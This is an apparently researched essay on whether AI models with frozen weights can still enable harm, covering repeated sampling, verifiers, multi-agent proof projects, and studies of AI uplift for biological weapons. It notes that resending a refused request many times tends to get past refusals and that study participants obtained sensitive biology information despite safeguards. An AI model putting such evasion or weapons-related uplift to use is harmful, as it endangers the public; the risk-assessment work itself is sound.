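In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an AI refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of theoretical computer science. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving up to three of them. Trying every combination takes about 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps, and the hypothesis was that the time for any method must grow at least as fast as 2<sup>*δn*</sup> for some fixed *δ* greater than zero. The new algorithms run in 2<sup>*o*(*n*)</sup> time, so as *n* grows, the exponent eventually becomes smaller than any fixed fraction of *n*. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), an internal Claude model found the core of the paper's algorithm with no human input.

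A result from December is closer to Byrnes's example. Every square matrix of complex numbers has an eigenvector, and the matrix maps the line through that eigenvector into itself. The invariant subspace problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space also maps some closed subspace into itself, apart from the zero subspace and the whole space. Mathematicians had worked on this for decades. Claude constructed an operator with no such subspace, as the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras explains in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026).

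If the weights stayed fixed while the models worked, as they usually do, frozen models can have ideas that generations of experts missed. A threat such as a new kind of cyberattack may require no more novelty than that.

Neither result required the model to invent a field. People had already posed the questions and developed the concepts, and the training data contained both. The proofs also seem to have been easy to understand. The counterexample is five pages long, and researchers published simpler refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis within days, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). A proof that depended on many new concepts, each building on the last, would probably have taken them longer to simplify.

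Byrnes's argument allows for this, because he thinks LLMs can combine familiar concepts in new ways. He says the same about programming. An older training set contained about two billion lines of code, which would take a person roughly a century to read non-stop. He suggests that someone who had read it all could, without learning anything new, do a programming task that takes a skilled human eight hours. But a sceptic can describe almost any success as recombination once it has happened. Byrnes's holdout experiment would be a fairer test, because it fixes in advance which concepts count as new.

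Byrnes's argument is stronger for whole fields of knowledge. A large group of brilliant people sealed in a virtual world for a hundred years would develop new sciences and new schools of philosophy. Byrnes thinks a group of LLMs would not, even with enormous context windows, and nothing published so far shows that he is wrong. In practice, though, AI companies can add this year's discoveries to the training data for next year's model, which then starts with those concepts in its weights.

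### How much new learning does the work require?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks training and long context windows might be enough for most purposes. In Patel's February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he placed in-context adaptation somewhere between a person's short-term and long-term learning. He said a person would need days or weeks to read a million tokens. He thought this kind of adaptation, combined with the broad knowledge that models get from training, "may just be enough" to produce what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre. He wasn't sure, but expected it to get most of the way to that goal. He also said "maybe all of the national security implications and the safety implications" could arrive without continual learning.

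Amodei's best example was programming. A new employee might take six months to understand a company's code, but a model can read the code into its context window and start work. Patel replied that programming is unusual because so much of what a worker needs to know is in the code, whereas nobody writes down most of what his video editors learn. Amodei answered that a model could study the history of past edits, read what viewers say online and interview the staff. His hunch was that AI would match an editor with six months' experience within one to three years.

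Amodei runs a company that sells frozen models, so he has a reason to play down what they lack. When Patel pointed out that models lose accuracy in long contexts, Amodei called this an engineering problem, to be solved by training models on longer contexts and fitting those contexts in the chips' memory. Byrnes would object that no context window could turn GPT-2 into GPT-5.

Still, the two views are compatible for a wide range of tasks. Byrnes describes what it takes to build new fields over decades, while Amodei mostly discusses work in existing fields. Alex made a related point that the main disciplines in AI research are mature and many improvements need almost no new concepts. Criminals and dictators are even less likely than researchers to need a new science.

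### Five questions to ask about a threat

To judge whether frozen weights would prevent a particular harm, we can ask:

1. *Is the necessary knowledge in the training data, or can the model read it when needed?* A model can easily pick up a file format or a bank's rules from a document. The restricted models suggest that it would struggle to learn an unfamiliar science that way. Some knowledge is also tacit, such as the feel for when a laboratory procedure is going wrong, so there may be nothing adequate to read.

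2. *Can a person or a successor model do the learning?* A frozen model can advise someone who learns from failure, and its developer can train the next version on what went wrong. Timing matters, because a release due in three months is no help in an operation that lasts three weeks.

3. *Can the system repeat failures cheaply and recognise success?* A model that fails to prove a theorem can try again, and a proof checker will tell it when it has succeeded. Repeated attempts may then do some of the work of learning. Nobody can count on a second try after a failure that leads to an arrest. Amodei's own remaining doubts are about tasks with results that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars.

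4. *Does an opponent change tactics during the campaign?* The rules of an ARC-AGI-3 game don't change because a player has worked them out. An adaptive defender may respond to an attack by closing the route that worked. The defender can also study a frozen model's habits, much as top StarCraft players suspect they did with AlphaStar.

5. *Must experience accumulate for longer than context and notes can hold it?* Astra's scores depended heavily on how much of its reasoning it could keep, even within a single game. A few days of work may fit in a context window, with notes to cover the gaps. Years of professional judgement may not.

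A task may require learning because the model lacks knowledge or because its opponent changes. People, successor models, repeated attempts and notes can each meet that need without changing the model's weights. Learning on the job is essential only if the need exists and none of these alternatives is enough. To rule out a threat from a frozen model, a sceptic has to show that all of them fail, because an attacker needs only one to work.

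The questions seem to give sensible answers in cases where we already know how well AI does. Famous open problems in mathematics have a large literature, a reliable test of success and no opponent, and frozen models have solved several of them. Patel's video editing has no opponent either, but much of the knowledge is unwritten, viewers' reactions are an ambiguous test, and the experience takes months to build up. Patel can tell a model what he wants, but his complaint is that he has to do so every time.

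The answers can differ between steps of a plan. In Smith's virus scenario, perhaps only the laboratory stage requires anyone to learn from failure. It is therefore better to ask the questions about each step than about the threat as a whole, because a single step that requires learning can stop the plan if nobody involved can do the learning.

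## Can copies, repeated attempts and search replace learning?

A person usually learns something from a failed attempt, but a frozen model is no more likely to succeed on its second attempt than on its first unless information about the failure reaches its context window. However, anyone with enough computing power can run the model thousands of times, and for many purposes only one attempt has to succeed. How far this makes up for the lack of learning depends partly on the number of attempts and each one's chance of success.

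### The arithmetic of trying again

Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds with probability *p*, whatever happens on the other attempts. All *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

Coverage is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least one attempt. If *p* is 1% for every task, 300 attempts at each give a coverage of about 95%. A model that fails 99 times in 100 would be far too unreliable to employ, but it could still be good for finding a proof.

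A person who also starts with a 1% chance of success, but learns enough from each failure to add one percentage point to her chances next time, needs only 23 attempts to have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The frozen model needs about 13 times as many. The extra attempts matter little if each costs a few cents, but they make the approach impractical if each takes a month in a laboratory.

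More attempts don't help when *p* is zero. If *p* is 1% for half the tasks and zero for the other half, 300 attempts at each task solve about 48% of them, and no number of attempts can solve more than 50%. The operator also can't observe *p* directly and has to infer it from the failures. Someone who started out thinking a task was equally likely to be impossible or just hard (*p* = 1%) should be about 95% sure it was impossible after 300 failures in a row.

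Real sets of tasks vary in difficulty, and this makes progress slower than the formula suggests. Suppose the values of *p* are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average share of tasks still unsolved after *k* attempts is then

∫₀¹ (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup> d*p* = 1/(*k* + 1).

Nine attempts leave 10% of tasks unsolved, 99 leave 1%, and 999 leave 0.1%, so each tenfold cut in failures takes about ten times as many attempts. On a single task with a *p* of 50%, by contrast, the chance that ten attempts all fail is about one in a thousand. The average improves slowly because the easy tasks are solved early, and later attempts go to tasks with a tiny *p*. More generally, if the density of tasks near *p* = 0 is proportional to *p*<sup>*b*−1</sup>, the unsolved share shrinks roughly as the power law *k*<sup>−*b*</sup>.

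*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found this pattern in real models. It used small models' answers to 128 mathematics problems and leading models' responses to 159 harmful requests that an attacker kept resending in altered forms. On each problem, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially as the number of attempts grew. The average across problems followed a power law where there were enough very hard cases. Llama 3 8B didn't have enough requests that almost never got through, and its average didn't follow a power law. The formula also applies to safeguards. If a model refuses a request 99% of the time and each refusal is independent, 300 tries will probably get an answer.

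### Ten thousand attempts

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested repeated attempts on a large scale in *Large Language Monkeys*. On SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real faults reported in open-source software, the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best system of the time fixed 43% with one attempt. Five attempts by the DeepSeek model beat one by GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the same software framework, for less than a third of the price.

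Weak models made some of the largest gains. Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of a set of programming contest problems on its first attempt and 7.1% within 10,000. Pythia-160M, a very small model, went from 0.27% to 57% on a set of mathematics problems. The second result probably overstates the model's ability, because the test marked only the final answer, and a model that guesses 10,000 times will get some answers right by luck. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions with correct answers and found the reasoning sound in more than 90% of them, but those solutions came from a much stronger model working on easier problems.

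All eight Pythia models scored zero on the programming contest problems, even after 10,000 attempts at each. Brown and colleagues suspect that the models had seen too little code in training. For practical purposes, *p* was zero here, and anyone who wanted a solution needed a different model.

Repeated attempts also leave the problem of picking out the correct answer. On the mathematics problems, the share that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved at least once rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000. But when Brown and colleagues picked one answer per problem, by majority vote or with a second model that scored the attempts, the largest improvement in accuracy over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%. A majority vote can't find a rare correct answer because it picks the most common one.

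### How good does the verifier have to be?

A verifier is anything that tells a successful attempt from a failed one. Suppose 1% of a model's attempts are right, and the verifier passes every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. In 10,000 attempts there will be about 100 right answers and 99 wrong ones that pass, so an accepted answer is right only about half the time. If *s* is the share of attempts that are right and *f* is the share of wrong ones that pass, the chance that an accepted answer is right is

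*s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*f*).

The formula doesn't include the number of attempts, so running the model a million times produces more accepted answers, but half of them are still wrong. On a harder task, where only one attempt in 1,000 is right, about 9% of the answers the same verifier accepts are right.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how much this matters in programming. They generated at least 200 solutions per task on one set of simple programming problems and 50 on another, then ran the solutions that passed the original tests through a much more thorough set of hidden tests. One of these programs was supposed to pick out the positive numbers in a list, but it wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers. The original tests contained only whole numbers, so they missed the error.

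Weaker models produced more of these false positives. For many of them, even an unlimited number of attempts filtered by the original tests would not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues also found that if a false positive did four times as much harm as a correct solution did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for each of the four models they analysed. With a high enough penalty for errors, it was zero. More attempts became counterproductive because the model solved the easy tasks almost at once, which left the later attempts to tasks where a passing solution was more likely to be wrong.

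The experiments used small programs and 2024 models, and for some model families the false positives grew slowly enough that many more attempts were worthwhile. But the ceiling follows from the formula, so it applies to later models too, whenever the verifier sometimes passes wrong answers. A criminal who tests an attack on his own machines is relying on such a verifier, because an attack that works there may fail on the target.

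Mathematics is the main exception because proofs can be written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step, so *f* is essentially zero. A Lean proof can still prove the wrong statement, but people can check one statement far more easily than a million lines of argument.

### Search that keeps its best attempts

Independent attempts throw away everything that the failures got right, which wastes a lot of work on a task with many steps. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time. If nobody can check the work until the end, a complete attempt succeeds about once in 1,000 tries, and a 95% chance of at least one success takes about 3,070 complete attempts. If a verifier checks each step and the system saves every success, the task takes an average of 20 single-step attempts.

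AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is a search of this kind. The user supplies a program to improve and code that scores any version of it. AlphaEvolve keeps a store of scored programs and prompts a Gemini model with some of the better ones to generate a change. It then runs and scores the new program and adds it to the store. Gemini's weights stay fixed, but its later proposals start from much better programs than its first ones did.

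AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than applying Strassen's 1969 method twice. It also found a scheduling rule that recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. To test whether the store of earlier programs mattered, the researchers turned the evolution off, so that the model always started from the original program. The results got worse, so the improvement didn't come only from asking the model many times.

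AlphaEvolve's store of programs does some of what memory does for a person, because it keeps what worked where the model can see it. But it doesn't make the model a better programmer, and the search starts again on the next problem. AlphaEvolve also needs a score that rewards partial progress, such as a program's speed. Opening a safe is hard to score this way because a safe that is nearly open looks much like any other locked safe.

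Later methods do without some of this machinery. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) cites recursive self-aggregation, in which a model repeatedly combines its own candidate answers into better ones. With this method, Qwen3-4B, a small model with public weights, matched larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. Goemans and colleagues conclude that tests before release may miss abilities that users later draw out by giving a model more computing power or better software. They also point out that a malicious user may not need to break a leading model's safeguards if a freely available model can catch up in this way.

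### Thirty thousand theorems on the record

The largest searches so far have been translations of famous proofs into Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. Andrew Wiles published a 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995, and mathematicians expected a computer-checked version to take years. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents produced one in 11 days. According to Anthropic, the proof contains 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of code.

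The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The project succeeded after it moved to Prove2Me, a platform for breaking large proofs into pieces that people and AI agents can work on in parallel. DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, helped build it. Prove2Me keeps a graph that links every statement to the smaller statements it depends on. An agent can look up which pieces are ready to prove, take one, and use any theorem that Lean has already accepted, without needing to know who proved it or how.

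This makes up for much of what a frozen model lacks. An agent that started with an empty context on day 9 could build on everything the others had proved since day 1 and trust all of it. Notes are less reliable, since a wrong note misleads every agent that reads it. Agents could still waste days trying to prove a false statement, so other agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone worked on it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that these checks caught several false statements early. On day 3, for example, one agent pointed out an error in another's claim about the coefficients of certain functions, and the second agent abandoned its planned proof.

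People played a small part. They set priorities now and then, and wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal.

Anthropic then repeated the task with 1,000 agents and without Prove2Me. One agent led and 999 helped, with no direction from a researcher. The agents claimed tasks and left notes in a shared general-purpose database, and submitted proofs to a common file store, where a grader checked them (Martin and colleagues, 2026, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*). They finished in 28.7 hours, with a third as many output tokens and a proof one-seventh as long.

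The extra agents can't take all the credit for this, because they ran on a newer model and Martin and colleagues gave them a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas (smaller results) that the first project had already proved. But the lemmas show how a record can last longer than the agents that made it. The second team started with results that the first had to work for, like a new employee who inherits a good set of files.

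The other giant project was the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof runs to roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. In October 2026, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* announced a complete Lean version. Dozens of agents, directed by the company's engineers and mathematicians, wrote its 43.1 million lines in 24 days. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, reports that the agents started from a blueprint and that the sources included 715 papers and books. The work turned up 34 noteworthy departures from the published record, including a problem in the argument for one important theorem, which the team avoided by using a different argument.

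A team led from Tsinghua University had been working on the same classification with a system called FormaTheoria. It keeps a map of the proof that also records failed routes, so that later agents don't repeat them, according to 韩 (Han, 2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*. This is closer to what people mean by learning from experience than a list of proved theorems, which only shows an agent what it can use.

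These projects mostly checked mathematics that people had already published, although Axiom's also produced a new result in group theory. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard, who holds a five-year grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, praised Claude's achievement but said we learn nothing about mathematics from it. Like the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the projects built on existing concepts, so they don't undermine Steven Byrnes's argument that frozen models cannot absorb a new field. They do refute the weaker idea that work lasting weeks, with thousands of interdependent steps, requires a worker who learns.

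### When more agents stop helping

In early 2026, Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks, costing just under $20,000. Each session started with an empty context, so the agents kept progress files and lists of failed approaches for one another. The compiler reached 100,000 lines and could build the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system.

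While the compiler was failing many separate tests, each agent could work on a different one. But compiling Linux was a single giant task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's changes, achieving no more than one agent would have. Carlini, rather than the agents, noticed the problem and found a way to divide the task. He had GCC, an existing compiler he knew to be reliable, compile most of the files and left a random selection to the new compiler. If Linux then broke, the fault had to involve those files, so each agent could look for a different fault.

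Eventually the project stalled anyway. New features kept breaking old ones, and Carlini tried hard to fix several remaining faults but didn't fully succeed. He thought the compiler had nearly reached the limits of the model, Claude Opus 4.6. The previous model, Opus 4.5, could write a compiler that passed large test suites, but not one that could compile any large real project. That improvement came from a new model release, and more sessions with Opus 4.5 might never have produced it.

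The part of a job that has to happen in sequence also limits what a team can do. If that part is a share *σ* of the work, *N* agents can speed it up by a factor of at most

1 / (*σ* + (1 − *σ*)/*N*),

a rule known as Amdahl's law. When a tenth of the work is sequential, 1,000 agents finish less than ten times as fast as one. In FormaTheoria's proof of one major theorem, the longest chain of results, each depending on the one before, was 458 deep. Running independent tasks in parallel made the system 4.2 times as fast, according to Han. That is useful, but it is a long way from one month's work in an hour.

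Talking to one another doesn't always help agents either. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 open-source projects for security flaws, according to ZenML's *Multiagent AI Systems in Production*. In one version each agent worked alone on its own section of code, and in the other they shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings. According to the summary in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, the two methods found similar numbers of flaws for the same number of tokens. This makes sense if finding one flaw doesn't help much in finding the next, whereas proving one theorem can be a step towards proving another. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) adds that agents work together well when they treat one another as tools, with clear requests and answers, but still struggle when they have to deal with one another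 as lasting peers with their own goals.

### A thousand copies of the same mistake

The coverage formula assumes that attempts fail independently, but copies of one model have the same weights, so they have the same gaps and systematic errors. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model misunderstands a situation so badly that every copy fails. Then all the copies will fail at least 20% of the time, whether there are a thousand or a million of them.

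Copies may also be unreliable checkers of one another, because they can make the same mistakes. In the earlier case, half of the accepted answers were wrong. If we added an independent second check with the same 1% error rate, about 99% of the answers that passed both checks would be right. But if the second checker accepted exactly the same wrong answers as the first, only about half would be right, even though the operator would have more confidence in them.

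The Gradient Institute lists this among the main ways teams of agents fail. Agents built on similar models tend to be vulnerable to the same inputs, and they can reach a false consensus by reinforcing one another's errors instead of judging independently. Similarly, Goemans and colleagues say that if one or two models become dominant, a subtle flaw in them turns up throughout society.

Copies of a model don't behave identically, and how similar they are is an empirical question. Every output is partly random, and an agent that has just spent hours on a proof has a different context from one seeing it for the first time. The Fermat agents did catch one another's mistakes. But Lean checked the proof, so an error that every agent shared could delay the proof but couldn't get into it. Agents planning a fraud have no equivalent check. If they all misunderstand how banks investigate suspicious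 payments, reviewing one another's plans may only make them more confident.

An operator can reduce the problem by mixing models from different developers, or by giving copies different instructions and information. A human expert may help more than either, because an expert is less likely to make the same mistakes as the model.

### One chance, slow answers

With only one attempt, *k* is 1 and the chance of success is *p*. Copies can still draft a thousand plans, but somebody has to choose one without seeing any of them tried. That choice depends entirely on judgement, and Brown and colleagues found majority votes and scoring models disappointing as ways to choose. Against an alert defender, a second attempt may have a lower *p* than the first, because the first revealed the method.

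Slow feedback is a subtler obstacle. If each test takes a month, 300 in a row take 25 years. Three hundred laboratories working at once could finish in a month, but few people who want to do harm have access to that many, and extra laboratories don't help if each experiment depends on the result of the last. The person in the earlier example who needed only 23 attempts would take almost two years, which is slow but possible. Learning is therefore more valuable when each attempt takes more time or equipment.

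Prompt feedback can also be uninformative. If the polls shift after a propaganda campaign, the campaign may have caused it, or something else may have, such as a change in petrol prices. Anthropic recommends autonomous agent teams for well-scoped scientific work with clear success criteria, such as rewriting an old program so that its output matches the original's, but few political aims have a comparable test of success.

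Sometimes an operator can turn a task of this kind into one that suits a frozen model. Burglars can practise on the same make of lock, and an attacker can build a replica of a company's network and let agents fail there any number of times. The attempts then take few resources, stay private and are easy to score. The attacker has replaced one verifier with another, and the earlier arithmetic applies to the new one. If the replica differs from the real network in a way that matters, a plan can pass every rehearsal and still fail in the real attack, and more rehearsals on the same replica will not reveal the difference.

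## Could a frozen model help someone make a biological or chemical weapon?

An AI model can give advice on making a weapon, but a person does the work. That person can learn from failed experiments, so the model's frozen weights need not prevent it from being useful. The important measure is uplift, which is how much more someone achieves with the model than with other available resources, such as search engines and textbooks.

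### Where advice can help

An attacker has to plan, acquire materials and equipment, produce the agent and deliver it. Planning and acquisition depend mostly on written knowledge, which language models have in abundance, although a supplier can refuse an order or call the police. Production also requires tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain by doing, and troubleshooting, because experiments fail for reasons that the written method doesn't mention. Delivery may require both, and an attacker can hardly rehearse it in full. Chemical weapons involve the same stages, but chemicals don't die or mutate, so a written method probably transfers more reliably between laboratories, although the person following it still needs skill.

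The chance of a successful attack is *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub>*p*<sub>3</sub>*p*<sub>4</sub>, where each factor is the chance of getting through one stage, given success at the earlier ones. A model that made every stage 1.4 times as likely to succeed would make a successful attack about 3.8 times as likely, while the same improvement in planning alone would make it only 1.4 times as likely. If the attacker had no chance at one of the other stages, the attack would fail however good the plan was.

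*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) relied on this point when it concluded that the public models of the time did not meaningfully add to the risk from internet access. It argued that information was only one of the things an attacker needed, and that nobody had shown how better information would affect the rest. Models have improved a great deal since then, but that argument still has some force.

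### Better than virologists on paper

The best-known test of troubleshooting in this field is the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems in virus experiments and leaves out explicitly hazardous material. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), 172 of the test's 279 questions include images. Solvers must identify every true statement in a list, which makes guessing hard. Human experts scored 22% in their own specialities and the best models scored about 45%, according to *AI designs genomes from scratch & outperforms virologists at lab work*, an interview with Richard Moulange. OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, did better than 94% of the expert virologists.

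Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, reached similar conclusions. In December 2025, its *Frontier AI Trends Report* rated the best models up to 90% better than human experts at helping with failed laboratory experiments. AISI also found that non-experts with access to AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as those with only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. In AISI's internal studies, novices with AI could succeed at hard laboratory tasks.

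*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured how well novices did biology tasks at a computer with and without language models. The 57 participants, who had little or no experience of complex biology experiments, were given questions and tasks from eight tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some used several leading models, some used only the internet, and ten switched between the two. With models, the novices were 4.16 times as accurate as with only the internet, and they outscored experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. About 90% said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

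The models often did better alone than novices did with their help. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people were not using the models to their full ability, which suggests that the uplift could grow as users became more skilled, even if the models stayed the same. But the participants only answered questions, and someone who can pick the right remedy for a failed experiment from a list may still contaminate the next experiment.

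### The trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether such knowledge helps with laboratory work. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Staff gave them safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions on how to reach it. They could attempt each task as often as they liked.

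The five tasks imitated the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus common in gene therapy. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: keeping human cells alive and growing, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Neither this difference nor the difference on any single task was statistically significant.

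The secondary results were more favourable to the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The gap was statistically significant among people who attended nearly every session. When Hong and colleagues split the later tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A statistical model that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). So AI may have had no effect, or even slightly reduced success, but a tenfold improvement looks very unlikely.

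The trial was also less likely to detect an effect than its designers had planned. They had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the central tasks. So few participants in either group succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its results are therefore weak evidence about whether AI gives novices a modest advantage on the whole sequence.

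A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, says most experts and superforecasters had expected AI to help more, and several lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat. He warns that the trial tested only one threat model, a novice doing laboratory work, and that participants may have been slow to learn how to use AI. Two in five of those with AI never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment could help a model find the fault. But participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, so heavier use alone might not have helped.

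The models in the trial are also old. Most participants worked with systems such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available only in the last weeks. The trial took place in a supplied laboratory, so it doesn't show whether any of the nine people who succeeded could have done so if they'd also had to buy the materials and set up the laboratory themselves.

### Unskilled hands or bad advice?

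The novices in the trial may have struggled because they lacked the manual skill to do what the models could explain. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked this against the transcripts and notebooks. Their analysis, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, concentrated on the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable way to join them before doing any physical work.

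Many people in the AI group requested several pieces for this task and then used the wrong ones. Of the 60 who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having asked for the right ones. In their last attempts, only 33 used the right pieces, and only 29 of those also used a suitable method. Twelve people succeeded, which is 41% of those with a workable plan. The original count implied a success rate of 21%, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle.

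The models had often given wrong advice at a step that needs no manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that people who chose badly at that step might have failed in the lab anyway. But they found that 2026 models no longer made several of the consequential mistakes and handled poorly written questions better. They suggest that a new trial could show more uplift.

Here, retraining between releases took the place of learning on the job. The frozen models of 2025 couldn't learn from the novices' failures, but an attacker who waited a year could use a newer model that didn't need to learn from them. Lab work may still be a bottleneck even with better models, since most people failed even with the right plan.

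### Is practice the barrier?

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence specialist at George Mason University, has argued for years that practice matters more than information. In *Barriers to bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012), she used the American and Soviet weapons programmes to show that gathering information and expertise did not guarantee success. She applies the argument to AI in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. She argues that a written method contains only what its author could put into words, and that users have to adapt it to their own equipment, materials and skills.

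Her main example is the Soviet anthrax weapon. Scientists at a Russian institute designed it and sent detailed instructions and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, but the staff there couldn't make it. Production took five years. The staff learned what they were missing only when a team from the institute came to work beside them, and adapting the method to the new site took three additional years of experiments. The case is hard to dismiss because the staff were professionals with state support.

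Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also argues that tacit knowledge can belong to individuals, to teams or to an organisation's way of working. Individuals may not know that one of their habits is essential, and a team's knowledge disappears when the team breaks up. If she is right, a chatbot can't simply ask the expert for the missing details, because the expert may be unable to supply them. It also can't correct a habit that the user never thinks to mention. She adds that novices can't tell when AI advice is wrong, which fits what happened in the DNA task.

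The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is a useful test of this argument because it had money and scientifically trained members. It tried to make a weapon from botulinum toxin in the 1990s and failed. RAND researchers attributed the failure to a poor understanding of the bacterium and wrote in 2023 that AI could "swiftly bridge such knowledge gaps", as TechRound reported. But if the cult also lacked practice, it might still have failed at a later stage even with better explanations. It had more success with chemical weapons, and in 1995 its members killed more than a dozen people by releasing the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway. The cult's record is therefore more reassuring about biological weapons than about chemical ones, which the largest AI trials have not examined.

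Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of RAND argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025) that tacit knowledge is not a serious obstacle. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who made explosives for his 2011 attack without formal expertise. They also argue that a model can describe in words the elements of success in a technical project, such as obtaining materials and carrying out procedures. In their tests, three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance for recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. They assessed the quality of the guidance but didn't have novices follow it. When Hong and colleagues ran a similar test with novices, using newer models and a different virus, few participants finished.

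In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that people use "tacit knowledge" for skills that differ enormously in difficulty. A novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to run a whole procedure reliably or recognise a common fault takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt a method to local conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose an undocumented fault takes years. Jia and colleagues argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only the basic skills.

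The trial gives some support to both sides. More than half of the internet group learned to keep human cells alive without a teacher, though Hong and colleagues had expected this to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. This suggests that not every laboratory skill is a barrier. But both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to show than to describe. The trial also separated the tasks and supplied the laboratory, so it left out much of what Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers hardest, which is adapting a method to a new place and making all the stages work together.

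Unlike a written method, a model can also answer questions, look at a photograph and suggest what to try next. This puts it somewhere between Stepnogorsk's instructions and its visiting experts. How close it comes to the experts depends partly on how well it interprets the failed experiments and ambiguous images that everyday laboratory work produces, because a beginner needs the most help with those. Older tests used tidy images chosen for publication, so OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) introduced a test of 100 routine tasks.

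### Novices, scientists and states

How much a frozen model helps depends on who is asking. A novice needs help with everything and may not recognise a wrong answer. A trained scientist needs less help, but asks better questions and can check the replies. A state can hire people who already have the skills and give them years to practise.

The danger with novices is mainly that a model could help them make known weapons. Anthropic sorts its models by two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. Anthropic explained in September 2026 that a model reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can functionally replace the rare experts whose scarcity now limits the development of novel weapons. Its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, from the same month, treats that model as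 reaching CB-1.

CB-1 is a judgement about what a model could do, and Anthropic can make it without a successful laboratory trial. Anthropic's caution doesn't contradict the null result of Hong and colleagues. A developer has to decide before release, when its model is newer than any that a long trial has tested, and wrongly assuming the model is safe could cause enormous harm. According to METR's account of the trial, developers launched four leading models while it was running.

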